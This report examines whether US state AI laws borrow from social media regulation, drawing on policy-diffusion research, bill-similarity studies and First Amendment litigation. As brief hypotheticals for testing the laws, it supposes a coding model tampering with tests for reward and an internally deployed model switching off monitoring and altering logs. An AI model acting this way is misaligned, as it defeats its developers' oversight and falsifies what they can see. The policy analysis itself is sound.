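# Do US state AI laws modelled on social media regulation fit the risks of frontier AI?

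## Borrowed laws and frontier AI risks: the background

State legislatures have written most of the US law that deals specifically with artificial intelligence (AI). States have a general power to legislate for the safety and welfare of their residents. Congress can override state laws (preemption), but it has often passed no technology legislation that would do so. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls the states "regulators of first resort" for several new technologies, and privacy is the clearest precedent. California enacted its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018. By early 2025, at least nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws. Most of these also covered automated decisions about people, so they governed some AI systems without being called AI laws.

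States then passed laws that name AI. In 2024 Utah required chatbots to disclose, when a user asks, that they are not human. California and Florida required disclosures on some political advertisements made with AI, and Colorado imposed a duty of care on companies that build or use AI to make decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The same year Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, but still defended the state's role. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, "especially absent federal action by Congress."

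Congress has not yet decided whether to preempt state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would preempt them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft targeted state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November 2026 midterm elections, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

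US state AI laws are only partly modelled on social media regulation. Many of them concern harm from on-screen content, such as a faked video of a candidate, a sexual image of someone who never posed for it, or a chatbot's messages encouraging a child to self-harm. Legislators already had a way of thinking about such harm from years of arguing over social media. The state laws aimed at the most capable models have largely different origins. How much of state AI law comes from social media regulation, and can rules built for harmful content deal with AI models that could do large-scale damage if misused, or that act against their developers' instructions?

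### How policies spread between states

Political scientists call the process by which some governments' choices influence another's policy choice "policy diffusion". The field goes back to Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969). According to Baumgartner's 2006 essay of the same title, it began when Walker, who was running an internship program in Michigan's capital, noticed that lawmakers often asked agency officials whether other states offered precedents. In this literature, an innovation is a law that is new to the state adopting it (Gray 1973), even if a neighboring state has had it for decades.

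Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, the process by which states influence each other's policies, from convergence, the degree to which those policies become more alike. Two legislatures can pass near-identical laws because both are responding to the same scandal, with neither looking at the other. A resemblance between a social media law and an AI law is therefore a reason to investigate borrowing, but it needs support from other evidence, such as shared wording, a common sponsor or a legislator's own account.

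Why would one government follow another? Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish four mechanisms.

Learning means copying what worked. Before banning smoking in restaurants, officials can check whether restaurants lost customers in places that already had a ban.

Emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, means copying in order to resemble a respected peer. For example, a small city bans smoking because the big city nearby has done so. In their comparison from childhood, a child who avoids the stove after seeing someone burned has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated. Governments may also copy a peer because it shares their party rather than because it is larger. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives the example of Republican-controlled states that follow one another on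 voter identification laws.

States compete through policy in response to economic rivalry. For example, states that fear becoming "welfare magnets", drawing poor people from less generous neighbors, have a reason to cut their benefits.

Coercion is pressure from a higher level of government, as when the threat of losing federal highway money pushed states to raise the drinking age. Preemption is also a form of coercion, and it can backfire in the short run. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which barred new local smoking rules but delayed the bar for three months. Localities passed 89 new regulations in those months, compared with 16 in all the time before.

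To tell the mechanisms apart, Shipan and Volden tracked three kinds of antismoking rule in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. For learning, they measured the share of a state's population already living under a local rule of the same kind. For emulation, they checked whether the nearest bigger city in the state had the rule. For competition, they estimated how much business might leave by dividing the total population of cities within ten miles that lacked the rule by the city's own population. For coercion, they recorded whether the state had legislated on the subject or forbidden cities to. They found evidence of all four mechanisms. The effect of emulation faded faster than the others, and large cities learned more and imitated less than small ones.

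The learning measure captures the opportunity to learn and treats a policy's spread as a sign of its success, a weakness that matters a good deal for AI. Shipan and Volden defend this approach for smoking bans, which cities rarely repealed and public health researchers found effective. They concede that without such evidence it would be harder to say what anyone had learned. Most state AI laws are too new to have such a record. A legislator who copies one may believe it works, but the main thing they can observe is that another state passed it.

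The distinction affects how well a borrowed law is likely to work. Shipan and Volden expect learning to lead to good policy and warn that simple copying may produce policy that does not suit the place. Walker's notes cite an old complaint by several students of local government that dry, thinly settled Western states blindly copied forms of local government from the crowded East, where conditions were nothing like those of the Great Plains. The worry about state AI laws is similar, that rules modelled on social media regulation may not suit the risks of frontier AI.

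### Wording, structure and frame

States usually change a policy as they adopt it, which scholars call reinvention. Scholars had long treated reinvention as a kind of learning, in which later adopters improve on earlier ones. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) asked why some states reinvent while others copy verbatim. They compared the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, using the kind of similarity score used to detect plagiarism. Less professional legislatures, meaning those with shorter sessions, smaller staffs and lower pay, copied more. Small staff budgets seemed to be the main reason, though the evidence for this was not conclusive. In their account, legislators first decide that they want a certain type of policy, and then decide how much existing language to copy.

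That separation is useful, because a state can borrow at least three different things.

Borrowed wording is the easiest to prove. In the 1930s, following California's act of 1931, nearly every state passed a "fair trade" law letting manufacturers fix minimum retail prices. Phillips Sawyer (2015), in *California Fair Trade*, notes that the copies even reproduced a typo in the original. According to Walker, once someone had spotted the mistake, seventeen states instead copied, verbatim or nearly so, Arkansas's statute, which itself reproduced a model drafted by the National Association of Retail Druggists. Lawmakers still copy text this way, and Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error pasted in from an interest group's model bill.

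A law's legal structure consists of who owes a duty, what triggers it, who enforces it and what the penalty is. A legislature could take a rule that platforms must remove a post within a fixed time after a complaint, rewrite every sentence of it for a different product, and keep the same structure. Software that compares texts might find little overlap between the two laws.

A law's frame is its account of who causes a harm, who suffers it and what would fix it. One such frame has spread from European data protection law to American states. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by machine. Kohler finds an echo of it in American state privacy laws, which typically require disclosure, impact assessments and a chance to opt out. A state can write such duties in its own words, with different legal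 mechanisms, and still adopt the European frame. In that frame, an organization harms someone by using a machine to make a decision about them, such as whether they get a loan or a job, and the remedy is to give that person rights. This frame does not fit a machine that harms people without making any decision about them.

Frames are also the hardest of the three to trace. Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2018), in *Policy Diffusion*, tried to trace them for smoking bans, using 52,000 newspaper paragraphs from 49 states. They sorted the paragraphs into topics with a statistical model, then tested whether adoptions in the states that a given state usually follows predicted which topics came up in that state's newspapers. Adoptions predicted coverage of practical matters, such as the effect on bars and casinos, but not of moral arguments about freedom and health. The study covers press coverage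 of one policy, and its topics are narrower than a full account of culprit, victim and cure, so it cannot establish what happened with AI. It does give some reason to doubt that all parts of a frame spread together, since legislators may pick up another state's practical concerns but keep their own moral views.

### Frontier models and their risks

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI systems as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The definition is relative, so a frontier model of 2024 need not be one in 2026. State legislators wanted a more fixed threshold, and several based it on the amount of computation used to train a model. Being general-purpose matters as much as being advanced, because the same model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about virology,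 and its developer cannot make it safe just by selling it for one harmless use.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could lead to large-scale harm if someone used it, such as guiding an amateur through producing a pathogen, or finding and exploiting flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Developers look for such capabilities by giving a model test tasks. The capability is a property of the model and exists before the public uses it, whereas a harmful post or image is a single identifiable item.

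Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or follows habits that its developer did not intend. It can arise because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out its aims line by line, and the model may learn whatever habit earned the score. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever its program passes the tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the model does what a user wants and the user means harm.

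Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for instance to write code or run experiments, whether or not the public ever gets access.

Schuett and colleagues compare specific rules with broad principles. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, and moving towards rules later. This recommendation depends heavily on their stated assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers know most about safety practice but have incentives at odds with the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and access to information. These assumptions are also a reason to be wary of adopting a rule from another field, even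 one that worked well there, though anyone who rejects them has a better case for detailed rules from the start.

### Three situations and five questions

Three situations show where a given law does and does not reach.

In situation A, fabricated or harmful output reaches a person. For example, voters hear a fake recording of a candidate, or a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. The specific recording or message can be identified, and there is usually a victim or a parent who can complain about it.

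In situation B, a model gives a user expert help towards a biological or cyber attack, and nobody publishes the output. The model might explain why a lab culture keeps failing, or write code to break into a hospital's network. The eventual victims don't see this output, and the only person outside the company who does is the user planning the attack, who will not report it.

In Situation C, a developer uses a model only within the company, and the model acts against its instructions and conceals it. For example, the model might be told to leave the monitoring software alone, but switch part of it off and alter the logs. Perhaps no one has been harmed yet, and the developer may not know what happened.

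Five questions, put to each law in turn, bring out the differences.

1. Whom does the law bind? It could be the person who makes or posts something, the platform that carries it, the company that sells a product, or the developer that trained the underlying model.
2. What triggers the duty? A complaint can do it, or the user's age, or the size of a training run. In situation B a complaint is unlikely to come before the attack.
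3. When does the law apply? Many duties begin at publication or sale, and in situation C there may never be either.
4. What does the state learn? If Schuett and colleagues are right about how little regulators can see for themselves, a law without any reporting duty leaves officials dependent on lawsuits, journalists and whistleblowers.
5. What can the state do then? It might fine the company, order it to take material down, or make it change or withdraw a model. Some laws give officials a report to read and no power to act on the danger it describes.

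## How much state AI law is copied: the evidence

State AI bills are now too numerous to check by eye for copied wording. The states and Washington, D.C. introduced over 1,000 in 2025 and over 800 more by March 20, 2026. These figures are from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), as cited in the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

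Most of these bills do not become law. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 new AI laws in 46 states in 2025, and 109 in 29 states between January and July 1, 2026. Ten states with no new AI law by July 1, including California, were still in session. Counts based on a narrower definition of an AI law are much lower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* includes only laws that affect private companies building or using AI, and lists 27 for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

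### How software finds copied text

The simplest method is cosine similarity, which Hansen and colleagues used in their study of 12 policies. It compares how often each word occurs in two bills. On their scale, 100 means the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means no words in common. In their example of "safe haven" laws, which let a parent hand over an infant to the authorities, Indiana's 2000 law scored 71.2 against Texas's 1999 law. Indiana had copied some passages outright but lowered the age limit and added protection for the identity of the person leaving the child. Cosine similarity ignores word order, and two bills on the same subject will share some vocabulary even if neither drafter saw the other's work.

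Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, used a stricter method, an algorithm that biologists developed to match genetic sequences. It looks for the longest stretch of words that two bills share in the same order, adding points for each match and subtracting them for mismatches and gaps. For example, bills in Alaska and North Carolina both proposed a "compact for a balanced budget", but one made it article 6 of the state's code and the other made it article 80. The algorithm subtracts points for the different number but still treats the text on both sides of it as a single match.

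Legal boilerplate is a problem for this method because thousands of unrelated bills contain phrases such as "is amended by adding a new section to read". Linder and colleagues therefore compared each matched passage with a random sample of 1,000 other matches and lowered its score according to how closely it resembled them. A passage with a raw score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.4 to the sample would end up with a score of 60.

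The largest study of copying in AI bills is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. The researchers split each bill into sentences, kept those of at least ten words, and scored pairs of sentences by "fuzzy" matching, which counts the insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into the other.

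Suppose a model bill contains this sentence: "Each deployer shall complete an impact assessment before using an automated decision tool." (A deployer is a company that uses an AI system, which another company may have developed.) A state bill has the same sentence, but with "employer" instead of "deployer". Turning "deployer" into "employer" takes two edits, deleting the "d" and inserting an "m". Each sentence is 90 characters long, counting spaces and the period. The score is one minus the number of edits divided by the total characters in both sentences, or 1 − 2/180, which is 98.9%.

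Those two letters change whom the law binds, from every company using such a tool to employers alone. The "partial" version of the score, which Pham and colleagues used, also largely ignores additions, because it compares the shorter sentence with the best-matching part of the longer one. If a legislator copied the model's sentence and added "unless the deployer has fewer than fifty employees", the score would still be about 99%. Another bill might say, "Businesses must study how hiring software is likely to affect applicants before they switch it on." That duty is much the same as the employer's, but the score would be far below the 80% that Pham and colleagues required for a match. The method is therefore good at finding pasted text but poor at finding rewritten rules.

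### Three model bills

Pham and colleagues collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress. They compared these with three model bills, templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. A bill counted as "highly similar" to a model if it matched at least ten of the model's sentences at 80% or more.

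| Model bill | Highly similar bills | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday, a human resources software company | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois, California, New York, Washington, Oklahoma, Rhode Island |
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5 bills), Illinois, New York, Massachusetts, Washington |
| American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative policy group | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

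That makes 25 matches among 1,804 bills, or about 1.4%. The closest copy they describe is a federal bill, the US Senate's AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. It follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence for sentence, but leaves out the model's title on data security.

The Workday bill has the best-documented history. In early 2024 the news site The Record obtained the bill's text, which Workday had reportedly written and promoted, and found similar language in six state bills. Pham and colleagues largely confirmed this, though Connecticut's SB 2 fell short of their threshold for a match and they found one further match, Oklahoma's HB 3835. Matches dropped from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. They suggest that the press coverage and the campaign against the bill may have contributed to the drop, which is plausible, but the 2025 figure covers less than four months.

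A similarity score does not show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, yet four of the matching bills date from that year. The committee's drafters may have taken language from earlier bills, or all the drafters may have drawn on an older text. The study used the latest version of each bill, so later amendments could also have added the model bill's language to a 2023 bill.

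The 1.4% is probably well below the true rate of copying. Pham and colleagues tested only three templates, so they would miss a state that copied another state's law unless that law resembled one of the three. They also cut the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI keywords, which removed about three-quarters of their text on average.

### Who copies

Hansen and colleagues found a large link between less professional legislatures and copying. Their model predicts that a law in New Hampshire, which has the least professional legislature, will score about 21 points higher on similarity to an earlier state's law than one in California, which has the most professional. With a different index of professionalism, the gap is 14 points. An extra $100,000 in staff spending per legislator was associated with a score about four points lower, after accounting for session length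 and pay, but this result was not statistically significant in a model with looser assumptions.

These figures describe laws that passed, but a single legislator in any state can introduce a copied bill. Massachusetts has a full-time legislature, but its S. 2630 reproduces the text of California's law on frontier models, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*.

Linder and colleagues also applied their algorithm to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015 and found that bills shared more text when their sponsors had similar ideologies. This relationship appeared among the pairs with the most text in common, where actual copying is most likely. For the typical pair, ideological similarity was barely related to the amount of shared text.

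Republicans also shared more text across state lines than Democrats did. About 0.66% of pairs with two Republican sponsors scored above 100, against 0.43% of pairs with two Democratic ones. Linder and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that Republican voters reward loyalty to a common conservative agenda, which is easy to reuse in other states, while Democratic voters form a coalition of groups whose demands vary from state to state. If the pattern still holds, it would tend to reduce copying in AI law, because Democrats introduce most of the bills. They introduced over 75% of those sampled in *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum.

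Copying is easy to find in state advice to schools about AI. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) shows that Utah's and West Virginia's guidance shares wording with a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. State agencies can issue such guidance without a legislature debating each clause, so this copying is weak evidence of how much to expect in statutes.

### Do AI bills copy one another?

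In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) looked for diffusion in which states adopted AI laws and when, rather than by comparing texts. Using NCSL's list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states had enacted 27, they recorded whether each state adopted an AI law in each year and tested what predicted adoption. Two of the predictors concerned diffusion: whether a bordering state had adopted an AI law by the previous year, and whether an ideologically similar state had.

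Neither variable was a significant predictor of passing AI laws or introducing AI bills. States became more likely to adopt AI laws over time, but were less likely to do so when unemployment or inflation was high. There was weaker evidence that large economies and full Democratic control of state government made adoption more likely.

This is weak evidence against diffusion. The study covers 27 laws, so its estimates are very imprecise. In the model of first adoptions, a neighbor's AI law multiplied a state's odds of adopting one by about 2.4, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the published standard error runs from roughly 0.4 to 15, which is compatible with neighbors having no influence or a great deal. The study also treats all AI laws as one policy, so one state's committee to study job losses counts as a precedent for a neighboring state's ban on biased insurance algorithms.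 The study period ends before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which changed what legislators were trying to regulate.

Kim's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared the full texts of over 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity was between bills from the same state, where legislators reintroduced bills that had failed in an earlier session or introduced duplicates in the same one. Kim also found similar-sounding bills in different states, but only limited reuse of text from other states' earlier sessions, and concluded that similarity often reflects legislative routine and symbolic signaling rather than direct diffusion between states.

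*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference paper, also reports that copying between states is rare and mostly confined to definitions. It too covers more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, so it may well use the same data and should not count as independent confirmation.

To judge whether copying is rare among AI bills, we need to know how common it is among other bills. Linder and colleagues matched each bill, whatever its subject, with the 500 that looked most like it, and scored the resulting 225 million or so pairs for shared text. Only about 0.6% of the pairs scored above 100. Most bills in any field share almost nothing with most other bills, and none of the AI studies shows that copying is less common among AI bills than among bills on, say, insurance or schools.

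Linder and colleagues also checked their scores against NCSL's lists of bills on the same policy. A high score was a reliable sign that two bills belonged on the same list, but most pairs from the same list had low scores. States often pursue the same policy in different words. This seems true of state chatbot rules. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which opposes these laws, objects that they are spreading and that each state has its own definitions and compliance rules.

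Copied definitions can matter even when they are short, because the definition of a "deployer" or a "high-risk" system determines who must obey the rest of the law.

### What AI bills are about

Pham and colleagues also sorted their bills by subject, using software that groups words that tend to occur together. It produced 12 topics, which they merged by hand into seven clusters. A bill could belong to more than one cluster.

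| Subject | State bills | Congressional bills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 497 | 45 | 542 |
| AI task forces | 409 | 122 | 531 |
| Education | 277 | 58 | 335 |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 288 | 31 | 319 |
| Health | 170 | 19 | 189 |
| Law enforcement | 133 | 11 | 144 |
| Social media safety | 96 | 10 | 106 |

The largest cluster, content harm, combines bills on deceptive election media, sexual images, and labels or hidden data showing that AI made something. All 50 states and Washington, D.C. had at least one such bill. The 106 social media bills are a small part of all social media legislation, because the sample includes only bills that also use terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition".

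No cluster corresponds to frontier risk. The search terms included "frontier model" and "foundation model", but the sample apparently contained too few such bills to form a separate topic. A Vermont bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems was grouped under consumer protection.

Gluck and colleagues did include a category for frontier bills, which made up 2.9% of their sample of 210 bills from 2025. Generative AI bills made up 10.9% and chatbot bills 3.8%. These percentages are not comparable with the ACLU and Brown figures, because the sample leaves out election bills and changes to criminal law, which include many deepfake bills. The sample therefore understates how much attention legislators gave to harmful content, and even so, only a small share of its bills were about frontier models.

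A quarter or more of AI bills do not regulate anything. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills, found 3,124 on AI, and had a language model classify them, with human checks. They labelled 61.7% as regulatory and one in four as purely procedural, meaning the bill only set up a task force, study or report. The proportion appears similar in the ACLU and Brown sample, where 531 bills, about 29% of the total, are task force bills.

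Bills of that kind may also pass more easily. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) followed 386 bills up to October 2025 in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a study for the Brookings Institution. States had passed 38.6% of the bills on "responsible governance", many of which the researchers consider routine institution-building, and 15.5% of those on "transparency and trust", which include bills on deepfakes, chatbots and labels. About 80% of the transparency bills were still pending, so the gap may have narrowed since. Counts of introduced bills reflect legislators' worries better than they reflect what the law requires.

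An earlier Brookings study by the same team, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), found that the states introducing many AI bills tended to be Democratic-leaning states with younger populations, or high-income states with Democratic governors. The analysis used only each state's own characteristics, so it can't distinguish states that influenced one another from similar states that acted alone.

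### Colorado and the civil rights template

Two of the three model bills in the ACLU and Brown study have little to do with social media. The Lawyers' Committee is a civil rights organization and called its model the Online Civil Rights Act. The Workday text reappeared in bills such as Oklahoma's HB 3835, on discrimination by automated systems. The clearest evidence of copied wording in AI law therefore comes from a template that treats AI as a way of making decisions about people and unfair treatment as the main harm. This is partly because of which models Pham and colleagues chose to test.

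Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most ambitious law of this type. It covered "high-risk" systems used in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Its concern with discrimination comes from civil rights law, but many of its tools for dealing with discrimination come from privacy law, including telling people that a machine is involved so that they can act on the information. Gluck and colleagues trace this "notice and choice" approach to federal privacy principles from 1973, and point to early versions in the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

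No state enacted a law as broad as Colorado's in 2025. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, but the governor vetoed it, and Connecticut's SB 2 was cut to little more than disclosure rules before it failed. Industry and free-market groups argued that such laws would hold back innovation, and some critics compared them to the European Union's AI Act. Colorado's definitions did spread, however. Gluck and colleagues found its focus on "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" in laws that Utah and Montana enacted in 2025, and a similar structure in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas laws on government use of AI. This is consistent with the finding, in both the dissertation and the conference paper on AI bills, that states seldom copy one another except for definitions.

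Some states reached similar rules by extending their existing privacy laws. California's privacy agency issued regulations on automated decisions under the state's Consumer Privacy Act in October 2025, Connecticut amended its privacy law, and New Jersey began writing rules under its own. Detecting the link to privacy law in these states takes no software, because the AI rules fall under a privacy statute.

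On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the 2024 act and replaced it with new rules on automated decision-making, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Brennen describes the new law as much narrower and sees a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, though states continued to pass narrower consumer protections, such as limits on health insurers' use of AI. Anyone arguing that state AI law descends from social media law has to account for this civil rights and privacy template, which had its own model bills and flagship statute, and whose vocabulary remained in use after that statute was repealed.

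### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies measures how much text AI laws share with social media laws. Pham and colleagues compared AI bills with three model bills, none of them about social media. Kim compared AI bills with one another. Parinandi and colleagues did not compare texts, and Linder and colleagues examined only bills from 2015 or earlier.

The closest thing to such evidence is an incidental result from the ACLU and Brown software, which sorted bills into 12 topics by their vocabulary. It assigned Minnesota's SF 1857, which would bar minors from using chatbots for recreation, to "social media safety" with at least 70% probability. The most characteristic words of that topic are "user", "platform", "social", "medium", "content" and "minor". This is one bill, and the shared vocabulary may only mean that both kinds of bill concern children and screens.

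Researchers could test for copying directly and fairly easily. They could score AI bills sentence by sentence for similarity to the main state laws on minors' use of social media and on removing harmful posts, discounting boilerplate. As a baseline, they could run the same comparison with privacy and consumer protection laws. Heavy overlap with the social media laws but not with the others would be strong evidence of borrowing.

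A finding of little overlap would be less conclusive, since a state may have borrowed a rule's structure but not its wording. Comparing texts by meaning might catch some of those cases. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses a similar method to score AI policy documents by how closely their meaning matches descriptions of particular policy features, though it aims to evaluate proposals, not trace their origins. For now, evidence that states borrowed from social media law has to come from comparing the laws side by side and from what their sponsors said about them.

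## Social media laws that states drew on

Most state social media law consists of six regulatory tools, and legislators could use any of them in an AI law. All six apply to services that the public can use.

| Tool | Example | Who must comply | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal duty | California SB 981 | Social media platforms | A user reports a sexual deepfake |
| Content moderation report | California AB 587 | Social media companies with revenue of at least $100 million a year | The calendar: a report is due every six months |
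| Age check | Georgia SB 351 | Social media platforms | Someone has or opens an account |
| Age-appropriate design code | California's design code act | Businesses whose online services children are likely to use | Likely use by under-18s |
| Limit on addictive feeds | California SB 976 | Platforms with personalized feeds | The user is a minor |
| Warning label | Minnesota House File 2 | Social media platforms | Someone opens the platform |

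California defines a social media platform as a service where, among other things, users can list their social connections and post content for other users to see, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time does not fit that definition, so a state that wants to apply one of these tools to AI has to rewrite at least the part about who must comply.

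### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two federal limits have shaped all six tools. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. R Street Institute's *Lawmakers "Move Fast and Break Things" when Regulating Social Media* traces the law to a lawsuit against Prodigy, a company whose message board carried an anonymous post accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of dishonesty. The court held Prodigy liable because it moderated its boards and had missed this post. A site that moderated nothing would not have been liable. Congress passed Section 230 so that websites could moderate without becoming liable for everything they missed.

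States therefore can't easily hold a platform liable for what its users post, but they can regulate the platform's own conduct. Georgia's SB 351, for example, limits the use of personal data to target ads at users under 16. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 does not block this rule, because the rule concerns what platforms themselves do. It is less clear how Section 230 applies to generative AI, since a chatbot composes its own replies. R Street notes this uncertainty, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed removing the protection for generative AI.

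The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict or compel speech by companies as well as individuals. The outcome of a case often depends on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, is easier to satisfy. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, and covers rules that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information.

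Most of the lawsuits come from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix. It usually brings a "facial" challenge, which asks the court to strike down a whole law rather than block its use against one company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that anyone bringing such a challenge must work out everything the law covers, then show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. When NetChoice fails to do this, the law survives for now, but the court has not found it constitutional.

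In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that current doctrine leaves states little room to regulate content moderation. Courts now treat a platform's choices about what to remove or promote as editorial judgment, like a newspaper's choice of articles. Mei regrets this result, and argues that AI-generated content is also protected speech despite the harm it does.

### Removal duties

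California's AB 1394 requires a platform to permanently block an item that a user reports as child sexual abuse material if there is a reasonable basis to believe the report. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to block other copies. A platform that breaks these rules can owe the person who reported the item up to $250,000 per violation, according to the California Legislature.

SB 981 applies much the same procedure to sexual deepfakes. The platform must confirm that it has received a report within 48 hours and give an update within a week. It has 30 days to reach a decision, or 60 if circumstances beyond its control cause a delay, as Legalfina's *Section § 22670* explains. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 981*, also requires the platform to hide the image while it decides. Only California residents with an account on the platform are entitled to use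 the reporting system.

Here a state reused a legal structure, and it worked because the two harms are so alike. In both cases, someone can see the image and identify it. AB 1394 requires the report to contain enough information for the platform to locate the material. Removal duties come closer to conflicting with Section 230 than the other tools do, because the platform's liability arises from something a user posted.

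### Content moderation reports

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. A later amendment added the distribution of controlled substances. They also had to report how many items they had flagged in each category, how many they had acted on, how often users had viewed and shared those items, and how many appeals had succeeded. Companies that omitted or misrepresented required information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

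X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in 2023. The trial judge refused to block the law, treating the reports it required as factual disclosures under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, accepted that the law was a transparency measure but asked, "transparency into what?" He reasoned that a company gives its opinion on a political controversy when it explains whether it counts a post about election fraud as misinformation. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could survive it. The court suggested that the state could have required less, such as disclosure of whether a company moderates certain categories at all, without making the company define them.

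In February 2025 California settled, agreeing that the category reports violate the First Amendment and paying X almost $350,000 in legal fees, according to Courthouse News. Companies must still publish their terms of service, explain how they enforce them and tell the state about changes twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*. The law professor Eric Goldman calls the statute "basically a smoldering wreck" in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*.

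AB 587 is the social media law that most resembles a reporting duty for AI developers, so the reasons it failed are relevant to AI laws. The Ninth Circuit distinguished it from Texas and Florida laws that required platforms to explain how they moderate in general, without naming controversial topics. A law that requires a developer to report test results or accidents seems safer from legal challenge than one that requires it to report its views on hate speech. It could still fail, because the court also rejected the idea that every disclosure a business makes about its own activities is commercial speech.

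### Age checks

Texas's H.B. 1181 applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must verify visitors' ages or face fines of up to $10,000 a day (Easley, 2026, *Screening Speech*). In two earlier cases about sexual material online, *Reno* and *Ashcroft*, age checks had not appeared to be the least restrictive way to protect children, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*.

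In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the Texas law (summarized in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, 2025). The majority saw proving one's age as a modest burden on adults. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing for strict scrutiny because the law places a content-based burden on adults' access to speech that the Constitution protects for them, SCOTUSblog reports.

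The scope of *Paxton* is disputed. The free speech group FIRE argues that it should apply only to speech that states may lawfully keep from minors, a category that excludes most social media posts. R Street points to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court also doubted that states could punish companies for showing children protected speech without their parents' approval.

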